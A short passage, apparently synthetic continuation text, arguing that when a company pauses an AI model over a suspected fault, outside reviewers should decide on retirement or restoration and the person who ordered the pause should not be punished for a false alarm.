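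Over the following days, people who didn't build the model should check the evidence. If they confirm the fault, the company can turn the pause into a retirement and say plainly that it is final. If they find that the model was safe, the company should restore it without punishing whoever ordered the pause, because someone who correctly acts on a 20% chance of a fault will raise a false alarm four times out of five.
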